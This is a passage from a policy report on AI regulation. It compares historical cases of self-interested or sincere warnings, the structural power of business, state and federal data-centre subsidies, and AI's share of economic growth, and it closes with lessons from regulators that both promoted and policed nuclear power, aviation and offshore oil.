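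### The atomic scientists: sincere and mostly ignored

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no commercial interest in it. In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department a secret report. They argued that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

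Franck and his colleagues were challenging their own government in wartime, and army security was already watching one of them, Leo Szilard. A panel of four senior scientists on the project told the government that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report. The government's response was level 0 on the question that mattered most to Franck and his colleagues.

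The scientists had more success after the war. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in nuclear research, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. It put a civilian commission in charge and forbade private ownership of the materials needed for a bomb, a level 5 restriction on private industry within a year of Hiroshima. But Congress was also eager to keep nuclear secrets from other countries, and the law didn't restrain the government's own production of bombs.

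The Baruch Plan of June 1946 proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities and that the United States give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violations. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

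The atomic scientists were the most sincere of the three warners and DuPont the least, but the strength of governments' responses ran roughly in the reverse order. Three famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that distrust of the warner seldom decides the outcome. Governments acted when they had independent evidence or an easy means of control, or when the measure suited them for other reasons.

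The DNA scientists resemble today's AI developers most closely, because they made the hazard themselves, asked for rules and preferred rules they had helped to write. However, their pause cost much less, because they stopped only certain experiments for a few months and had no shareholders or bills for hundreds of billions of dollars. AI developers also depend mainly on private money, so the American government can't control them by attaching conditions to research grants.

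Like DuPont, AI companies have a business to protect, but DuPont could replace CFCs with a safer product, and a ban moved customers to the substitute. A license for frontier AI might protect the few companies that sell the hazardous product, so the suspicion that they want to shut out rivals deserves more weight than it did for CFCs. It would deserve less weight if the license required safety measures that reduced the danger, because the companies would then be profiting from a safer product, as DuPont did.

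The atomic scientists differ most from the AI developers in their motives, since they were government employees and contractors asking their own side to hold back. Their experience suggests that even a dramatic sacrifice by an AI company might not change policy. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, officials who want the United States to have the most powerful AI could fully believe its explanation and still encourage its competitors to continue.

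Independent evidence may therefore persuade officials more than another sacrifice by a developer would. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which could let officials learn about the danger from someone who isn't selling the technology. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That supports part of what Amodei says about self-improvement. But METR could do this only at Anthropic's invitation, and officials who distrust the company may also distrust evidence it chose to share.

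## Public money, data centres and the state's stake in AI

Officials can believe a developer's warning and still hesitate to act on it, because strict rules might drive away investment their government depends on. This influence is called the structural power of business, and firms have it even if they never lobby.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of why governments look after business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid them to do many things but can't easily order them to invest, so it has to offer them attractive conditions. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, so politicians look after business even when no executive asks them to. Good Authority, a political science site, illustrates the idea with the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg,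 who warned before an election of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things".

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block explained how governments could come to protect business interests without businesses planning it. Owners mostly look after their own firms, and each decides whether to invest partly by guessing how the government will behave. If many lose confidence at once, investment falls, and tax revenue and the government's popularity fall with it. Officials learn to avoid policies that would cause this, including some that no company would have organized to fight. Block thought officials had more freedom during wars, when the government runs much of the economy, and during depressions, when there is little private investment left to lose.

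Carpenter and Moss's strict standard for regulatory capture requires intent and action by the industry. If an official shelves an AI bill because he is worried about the stock market, that isn't capture under their standard. The difference matters for remedies because limits on lobbying and campaign donations wouldn't address his worry.

Companies often remind officials of what they could lose. The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI threatened to relocate if the American government didn't give it enough support. An explicit threat like this is lobbying, but it works only because the government wants the investment. In Wisconsin, 15 organizations hired 59 lobbyists to push for a data center tax break in 2023, according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be*. They probably wouldn't have paid for so many if structural power had been enough to win the tax break.

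The theory can also overstate the power of business. Paster asks how capitalist countries came to adopt social benefits that raise employers' costs if business is so powerful. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* describes wide variation in how well business has kept tax increases off the agenda. A claim of structural power therefore needs evidence that officials believed investment was at risk and acted on that belief.

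### What American states give up

The most common form of state support for AI is a sales-tax exemption for data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models. News From The States counts 38 states with dedicated incentives. The conditions mostly concern investment and jobs. Virginia generally requires an investment of \$150 million and 50 well-paid jobs, while in Pennsylvania's smaller counties \$75 million and 25 jobs are enough.

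If a state with a 6 percent sales tax exempts \$7 billion worth of servers in a company's data center, it forgoes \$420 million. If the data center creates 100 permanent jobs, that is \$4.2 million per job. When the company replaces the servers a few years later, the state forgoes tax on the new ones too.

But the state loses this money only if the company would have built there anyway. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarizes a university study's conclusion that 70 percent of Georgia's data centers would exist without the exemption. If this share applied to ten data centers like the one above, the state would lose \$2.94 billion on the seven that would have been built anyway and gain 300 permanent jobs from the other three, at a cost of \$9.8 million per job.

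Georgia's actual figures are less dramatic. The state gave up \$474.2 million in fiscal year 2025. According to the study, the exemption created 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running data centers, and added about \$1.25 billion in value to the state economy, but only \$41.5 million of that came back as state tax. The net cost was about \$42,600 per job, or about \$264,000 if we leave out the construction jobs, which end when the buildings are finished.

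States have badly underestimated the cost of these exemptions. Texas expected to lose \$14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget cycle and now projects a loss of \$3.3 billion for 2028–29, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. Ohio projected a loss of \$136 million for 2025 but lost nearly \$1.6 billion, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (2026).

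Virginia has the world's largest data center market. Operators there bought \$33.2 billion of tax-exempt equipment and software in fiscal year 2025, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Bloomberg Government puts the exemption's cost to the state at \$1.6 billion, about 16 times the first annual projections. Fortune (2026) reported that a single Meta site in Louisiana will receive an estimated \$3.3 billion in tax breaks.

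There is no reliable national total for the revenue states lose to tax exemptions for data centres. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies and opposes these exemptions, said in a press release carried by AutoInformed that 14 of the states offering them don't publish their full annual losses. Officials in those states may know exactly how much a company has promised to invest but have little idea how much revenue the state is giving up in return.

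The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that the exemptions are not subsidies. Most states already exempt the equipment that other businesses use to make their products, so in the Union's view these states are only treating servers like other machines. This is a reasonable argument about tax policy, but it doesn't change how much revenue a state forgoes or how much investment it hopes to attract, both of which could influence the state's attitude to AI.

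### What the federal government gives and gets

The federal government also provides support through the tax code. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. The total deduction is the same, so the company gains only by saving tax earlier. A company that buys \$7 billion of servers gains about \$134 million compared with equal deductions over five years, assuming a 21 percent tax rate, a 5 percent interest rate and enough profit to use the deduction. The same law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent of the investment.

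In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, and Trump signed an order to speed up permits for such projects. That month the military also became a customer of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, when the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to \$200 million with each, a small sum for companies of that size.

Some deals give the US government a financial interest in AI companies' sales. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, paid for mainly with grants the company was already due to receive. The same month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there in return for a 25 percent share. Earning a share of each sale gives the government a reason to permit more sales, even when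 it also has a security reason to restrict them.

A loan guarantee would have given the government a larger stake. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the financing for the company's computers. With a backstop, taxpayers repay the lenders if the company can't, so the lenders charge less interest. She soon withdrew the remark, Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the chip-factory tax credit to AI data centers. If the government had guaranteed OpenAI's loans, a safety rule that stopped the company from selling its best model could have cost taxpayers billions.

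### Competition between states for data centers

A data center can serve customers thousands of miles away, so a company can make states compete for its projects. A state may attract projects from its neighbors if it is the only one to exempt servers from tax, but if every state does so, companies build roughly where they would have built anyway and no state collects the tax. Each state would be better off if they all ended their exemptions together, but none wants to be the first to end its own.

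Officials have said openly that they fear putting off investors. In 2024 Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a two-year suspension of his state's exemption because he thought the suspension would undermine investments companies had made in reliance on the exemption. When Virginia's Senate tried to end that state's exemption in 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats saw repeal as a broken promise that would tarnish Virginia's image with business, according to The Franklin News-Post. This concern for business confidence is much what Lindblom and Block would have predicted.

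The dispute held up Virginia's budget for four months. Under the compromise, the state kept the exemption but charged data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, up to \$600 million a year for the whole industry. Virginia had the most to lose if data centers moved elsewhere, yet it imposed the country's first tax of this kind.

Other states were bolder in 2026. Illinois and Ohio paused their exemptions for new projects. In Texas, 23 of the Senate's 31 current and incoming members signed on to a bill in November to end the exemption, even for data centers that already had it. The bill's author, Joan Huffman, said Texas "should welcome investment" but "should not write a blank check", according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*.

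Voters seem to have turned against data centers, and states seem to have had more projects than they could handle. By April 2026, large users wanting to connect to the Texas grid had asked for about 410 gigawatts of power, up from roughly 63 gigawatts in late 2024, and data centers accounted for 87 percent of the new total. Some of these applications were surely speculative, but a state with that many applicants can lose a few without much harm. A company's threat to build elsewhere is strongest when many states have spare power and few other companies want it.

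The governor of Texas went further and stopped approvals for data centers' grid connections and environmental permits until the grid operator had audited the projects. He was concerned about electricity rather than AI safety, but the pause slowed the construction of AI infrastructure more than any American AI safety law has, and it came from a state that had courted the industry for more than a decade.

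### Support in Europe, the Gulf and China

The European Union both subsidizes and regulates AI. AI Now reports that the EU has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. The AI Act, which gave the Commission power over the most advanced models, came before this plan, so it doesn't prove that public money doesn't affect regulation. Nine months after announcing the plan, the EU proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI, but late technical standards explain the delay at least as well as the plan does. A new stake in training large models should also have made the Commission more lenient on frontier models, but it kept the rules for those models on schedule.

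Britain's AI growth zones offer data centres faster planning decisions, help with grid connections and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. When Keir Starmer launched the policy as prime minister in January 2025, he said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. A government focused on growth would choose that order. But the AI law his party had promised still hadn't appeared by the end of 2026, after years of testing by the AI Security Institute.

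Gulf states often invest in AI companies themselves. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI. Restraining AI directly reduces the return on such a government's own shares.

China also supports AI heavily. In January 2025 it created a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about \$8 billion, and some local governments help companies pay for computing power. But China requires security assessments of chatbots, so a government can have a large stake in AI and still control what matters to it.

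### How much AI adds to American growth

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously, mostly because of imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If a company buys \$10 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add \$10 billion to investment and subtract \$10 billion for imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. The subtraction removes foreign production from the investment figure and doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

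*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, estimates how much AI spending contributes to economic growth. It adds up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the note estimates that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points, or about a third, of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, the estimated contribution was 0.75 points before subtracting those imports and 0.14 after.

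Estimates for 2025 are even further apart. The Harvard economist Jason Furman found that, before subtracting imports, investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. The analyst Joseph Politano, cited by Tom's Hardware, gave an estimate in between, attributing 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth to AI investment.

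Economists also disagree about what counts as AI. The national accounts have no separate category for it, and Soto and colleagues point out that their figure for power facilities includes equipment for factories unrelated to AI. It is also hard to work out what would have happened without the boom. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other industries would have grown more.

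These estimates don't measure how much a safety rule would reduce growth. If a rule had reduced AI's contribution by a tenth in the first quarter of 2026, growth would have been about 0.07 percentage points lower. A freeze on new data centers would have lowered growth far more, because AI's contribution depends on how fast spending rises and would disappear if spending leveled off, even at a record high. The growth figures are therefore a serious argument against a freeze, but a weak one against tests and audits.

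Officials may still be nervous about any rule on AI when the rest of the economy looks weak. Without AI spending, American companies' investment in equipment would have been shrinking, according to a Pantheon analyst cited in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026).

### The stock market

Share prices may matter more than investment. When shares rise, households feel richer and spend more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a blog post, estimates that if American households' real wealth stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. The effect on GDP growth is nearly as large as that of all the AI spending that Soto and colleagues counted in the first quarter.

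A fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 from June to December would have been enough to keep wealth flat. Seven large technology companies, all investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the index at the end of 2025, so a drop of around 20 percent in their shares would lower the index by about 7 percent even if no other share moved. A president who watches the market closely has good reason to fear such a drop.

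It is far from clear that a safety rule would make AI shares fall. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay to its next model, though that is only weak evidence. Officials who want to protect AI shares also have a reason to prevent accidents, because a serious one could lower prices more than a testing requirement would. Whether share prices discourage regulation depends on which risk officials think about, and the effects of a rule are easier to imagine than those of an accident that hasn't happened.

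### What officials say about AI and the economy

Many officials describe AI mainly as a source of growth. In 2025 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced a \$20 billion Amazon investment and declared the state "all in on AI", according to WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026). Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

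These public statements don't always reflect what decided an official's vote or veto, and they can change quickly. In November 2025 David Crowley, a Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, boasted that the state could be a data center hub for "the entire globe". By October 2026 he was promising to sign a repeal of the state's data center tax break. His Republican opponent, who had recently called data centers "an exciting new technology", also wanted repeal.

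### Does public support weaken AI rules?

The argument that public money weakens AI regulation has three steps, any of which can fail: support gives a government a stake in the industry, restraining the industry would then hurt the government's own interests, and officials therefore avoid doing so.

Governments would have much of their stake in data centers even without subsidizing them. If the Georgia estimate is right, most of the state's data centers would have come anyway, along with their jobs. A sales-tax exemption reduces what a state government earns from each new project. Local governments can gain a great deal from property taxes, and in Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers have provided about 30 percent of local revenue. But the officials with the most to lose from a slowdown in construction often have no say in AI safety. County supervisors, for example, don't decide whether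 an AI company must test its models.

Support can also give politicians a stake in an investment, because a governor who has celebrated it will be embarrassed if it fails. This effect of state subsidies is probably more important than any financial one, and harder to measure.

Whether regulating AI drives investment away depends a lot on the kind of rule. A company can avoid a tax on servers by putting them in another state. It can't escape California's SB 53 that way, because the law's duties fall on large frontier developers wherever their servers are. A state legislator may therefore gain nothing by weakening an AI safety bill to keep data centers from leaving. Federal officials have less reason to fear that companies will leave, since American developers need American customers and investors, but they have more reason to worry about total investment and the stock market.

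The last step, from costly restraint to weak rules, is the easiest to check, because several states have both subsidies and AI laws.

| State | Public support or stake | What it did about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Exemption cost \$1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | Governor vetoed a bill on high-risk uses in 2025 |
| Texas | Exemption cost more than \$1 billion in fiscal 2025 | Passed a 2025 law aimed mainly at deliberate misuse |
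| Illinois | Exemption cost \$370 million in its fourth year | Annual outside audits from 2028 |
| New York | Sales-tax exemption for data centers; public money for a computing consortium | Disclosure law, after dropping a ban on some releases |
| California | No dedicated data center exemption, but large tax receipts from technology workers' pay and shares | Disclosure law, after vetoing a stricter bill |

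Illinois is the best evidence against the argument. It was forgoing hundreds of millions of dollars to attract data centers when its Senate passed the audit bill by a wide margin. New York also regulated while offering tax breaks. California gives data centers less, but depends on the AI industry more than any other state. All three adopted rules, so a stake doesn't prevent regulation. But two of them first rejected or removed a stronger provision, and their stake may be why they ended up with a level 2 law instead of something stricter.

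Virginia fits the argument better. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. He said it would hurt job creation and discourage new business investment, which is close to what the theory of structural power predicts. But the bill was meant to prevent discrimination rather than catastrophe, so the veto doesn't show how he would have treated a frontier safety law. The comparison with Colorado supports the argument a little, because Colorado had no dedicated exemption for data centers when it enacted a similar law in 2024, though it later postponed that law.

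Party politics would explain the table about as well. Virginia and Texas had Republican governors when they made their decisions, and the other three states had Democratic ones. Youngkin had spent most of his career in private equity and might have vetoed the bill even if Virginia had no data centers. Virginia's decisions on frontier AI under Spanberger, a Democrat, will be a better test than his veto, because the state still has its exemption and its enormous data center market.

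The federal government has a larger stake in AI than any state, yet it took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials dare not act against the industry. But customers could turn to Anthropic's rivals, and the government did nothing to stop data centre construction. The stake may still discourage rules that would slow the whole industry, such as the limits on self-improvement that Amodei wants, much more than it discourages action against one company.

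### Subsidy as a symptom of belief in growth

Subsidies and weak rules may both come from the belief that AI will make a country or state rich. Officials who believe this will want to pay for data centres and also avoid regulating developers. In that case, ending the subsidies wouldn't produce stricter rules, because officials would still hold the belief.

What happens when support ends can help tell the two explanations apart. If the subsidies are the cause, a state should become stricter about AI some time after it stops paying. If the belief is the cause, officials who lose their enthusiasm should cut the subsidies and tighten the rules at about the same time, in either order. Illinois looks more like the second case. Its governor proposed a two-year suspension of the exemption in February 2026, and the Senate passed the audit bill in May, before he paused new incentives in June, according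 to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). But this is only one state, and people worried about electricity bills drove the pause in incentives, while people worried about dangerous models drove the audit bill.

Texas shows that support for data centers can collapse without making legislators more interested in AI safety. Huffman argued that repeal would provide revenue for schools and public safety, and the governor's pause was about the grid.

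Officials' belief in growth may also come partly from the companies themselves. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich uses the term "epistemic business power" for firms' efforts to shape what policymakers and the public believe. When companies persuade officials that AI will transform the economy, officials become more afraid of losing the industry, which strengthens the companies' structural power. The optimism that Leach found among senators may be an example of this influence.

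### Money as leverage for safety

A government that pays for something can set conditions. The NIH controlled risky DNA research in the 1970s because laboratories needed its grants. Under a 2022 law, companies that accepted American grants for chip factories had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

President Biden tried something similar with AI in January 2025, when he offered federal land for data centers. Companies building there would have had to meet security standards, and his order also called for assessments of how their models could affect national security. AI Now describes these conditions as narrow. The government's stake in the industry gave Trump some leverage too, but he didn't want to use it for this purpose. He revoked the order that July and offered federal land on easier terms.

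State exemptions, as currently written, give much weaker leverage. A company qualifies by spending enough money and hiring enough people, and officials don't bargain with it over anything else. Officials don't always enforce even those terms. Texas auditors found that six of the 20 facilities they reviewed didn't meet the law's requirements.

The companies that receive the money are often not the ones that give the warnings. In 2025, more than 83 percent of the benefit of Indiana's exemption went to Amazon, which rents computing power to AI developers, including Anthropic. A state could require operators of subsidized data centers to rent them only to frontier developers that accept outside tests of their models. This would give Amazon a reason to ask its customers to accept such tests. But Amazon could build in a state without that condition. The condition would work better if Congress attached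 it to federal tax breaks, because a company couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

States can use this leverage most easily before construction starts. After that, a state can still threaten to end an exemption that runs for 15 or 20 years, as Huffman's bill would do in Texas. The Texas governor would then face the objection Spanberger made in Virginia, that a state breaks a promise if it changes the terms after a company has built.

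## When the promoter is also the regulator: nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Governments sometimes give one public body a dual mandate to promote an industry and police its safety. This can weaken safety work even if nobody lobbies, because the agency responsible for restraining the industry is also expected to help it grow. The American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil all had a dual mandate at some point, and Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. All four had the power to stop a dangerous activity, which is level 4 on the scale, but failed to use it at a time when it mattered.

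### How promotion weakens safety work

Politicians tend to judge an agency with a dual mandate by the industry's growth, because they can count new power stations, for example, but not the accidents that careful inspectors prevented. This can draw the agency's effort away from safety. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well, rewarding that task draws effort away from the other.

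Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an official could order a test that would delay a reactor by a year, at a cost of \$50 million. Without the test, a hidden defect has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a \$20 billion accident. Over 40 years the expected damage is about \$800 million, or 16 times the cost of the delay. But an official who expects to stay for four years faces only a 0.4 percent chance of an accident during that time, while the delay is certain. An official whose only duty was safety would face the same small chance of an accident, but the delay would count against him much less.

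Bad news is also more embarrassing for an agency that promotes a technology. If it has told investors that the technology is ready, its officials will be tempted to keep an alarming test result quiet until they have solved the problem. Budgets can make this worse, because a legislature that wants more reactors or oil may fund those before it funds inspectors.

Regulatory capture in the strict sense requires the industry to act with intent, but a dual mandate to promote and regulate an industry can lead to leniency without it, because the law itself gives officials a reason to be lenient. A dual mandate also differs from simple ignorance. If it contributed to a disaster, we would expect some officials to have known about the hazard and their agency to have treated that knowledge as a nuisance.

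### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep building nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to use nuclear power, and protect the public from its dangers. In their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these functions proved incompatible within one agency. The AEC took safety seriously and never promised that accidents wouldn't happen, but its officials thought the industry's growth was more urgent. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

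In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more advanced type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. In August it voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before the reactor started. Commissioner Harold Vance explained that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

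Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports on license applications and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people.

These reforms passed as part of the Price-Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to help the industry get insurance. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to \$60 million. A General Electric executive told Congress that without further cover his company would stop work on a nuclear plant it was building in Illinois. The act added \$500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability per accident to the combined \$560 million. Walker and Wellock write that the senator behind the bill chose the \$500 million figure rather arbitrarily. A few months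 earlier, WASH-740, a study for the AEC, had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do \$7 billion of property damage, 12.5 times the liability limit.

The AEC commissioned an update of WASH-740 in 1964, before Congress voted on renewing the act. Reactors had become much larger, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update and told Congress only in general terms that the consequences could be greater than the first study had estimated. The public did not see the working papers until 1973. The AEC was reasonably worried about publishing a calculation that assumed the safety systems failed and did not include an estimate of how unlikely that was, but it could have explained this when publishing the number.

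Utilities ordered many more reactors in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. In 1967 a task force reported that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the fuel melted. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which floods the reactor with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC had started to build a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents, but it diverted money from the project to breeder reactors.

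In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the cooling water, about 90 percent of which flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Utilities were pressing for faster licenses at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder program.

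The AEC issued interim rules on emergency cooling in June 1971. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged them at public hearings that ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973, and scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they had doubts too. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Larger tests several years later suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the small model had indicated, so the AEC's confidence in the hardware was probably justified. By then, the AEC had lost a good deal of public trust because of its secrecy.

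President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on October 11, 1974, as Wellock and Boyle describe in *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, and a new energy research agency took over reactor development. Congress broke up the AEC without a disaster forcing it to. Critics had weakened the agency, and Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together after the 1973 oil embargo.

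### Japan's safety agency inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which had a duty to promote nuclear power, though NISA itself did not. Officials moved between NISA and other parts of the ministry, so one who was strict with a power company one year might be helping it expand the next. Japan had this arrangement even though it had joined an international convention that requires an effective separation between nuclear regulators and promoters.

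NISA and TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cut off all the plant's electricity. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could rise above 15 meters, although the main reactor buildings stood at about 10 meters. The company asked for more study instead of building defenses. NISA did not order TEPCO to act, and did not learn of the 15-meter estimate until March 7, 2011. The tsunami came four days later, and three reactors melted down.

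Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), its first independent inquiry. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In its summary, excerpted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blames "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and attributes the causes more to the regulatory system than to the competence of individuals. NISA's place in the ministry helps to explain why it tolerated the delays, but not why TEPCO kept the tsunami estimate to itself for so long, which could have misled an independent regulator too.

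In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the environment ministry, and restricted its staff from moving back to departments that promote nuclear power. Reactors had to meet tougher standards before they could restart. The authority refused one restart in 2024 because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. But in 2023 parliament moved the rule on how long reactors may operate into a law that the industry ministry administers, so a ministry that promotes nuclear power again has some control over its regulation.

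### The FAA from ValuJet to the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation from its founding in 1958. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, federal accident investigators recommended smoke detectors and fire-suppression systems in holds of that kind. The FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. In May 1996 a fire started in a ValuJet airliner's hold, which had neither, and the plane crashed, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency reconsider the airline's certification. After the crash, the head of the FAA and the transportation secretary assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but the FAA grounded the airline the next month.

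Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation that October, but the law still directed the agency to encourage the development of civil aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wanted to address a public perception that the agency's duties conflicted, and they wrote that they did not intend to change its organization or functions.

The FAA also continued to rely on manufacturers to check their own aircraft. It lacks the engineers to examine every part of a new design, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing has managed its own group of these employees since 2009. They represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

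Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual without fully understanding the change. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA's analysts then estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157.

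JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors that congressional investigators identified. Three were production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment. The other two were the conflicting loyalties of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA and the company's influence over its own oversight. The committee's Democratic majority conducted the investigation and condemned "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Both parties nevertheless supported a law in December 2020 that kept the system of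 delegation but gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could represent it and introduced penalties for putting pressure on them.

### Oil royalties and Deepwater Horizon

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected the government's income from offshore oil and also policed the drilling. According to Grossman (2011), Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982 to dramatically expand offshore drilling. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, concluded that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start. Drilling in deep water grew dramatically for two decades while the agency's funding stayed flat, according to a summary by the research consortium ARCUS.

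In the early 2000s the MMS paid for studies that questioned whether blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, could cut the strong pipe used in deep water. It then required companies to show that theirs could. But the official who approved the permit for the Deepwater Horizon's well later testified that he had not asked for this evidence. The well blew out on April 20, 2010, the blowout preventer failed to seal it, and 11 workers died.

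Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced within weeks that he would divide the MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Britain had made a similar change after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, moving offshore safety from the energy department to its general workplace safety regulator.

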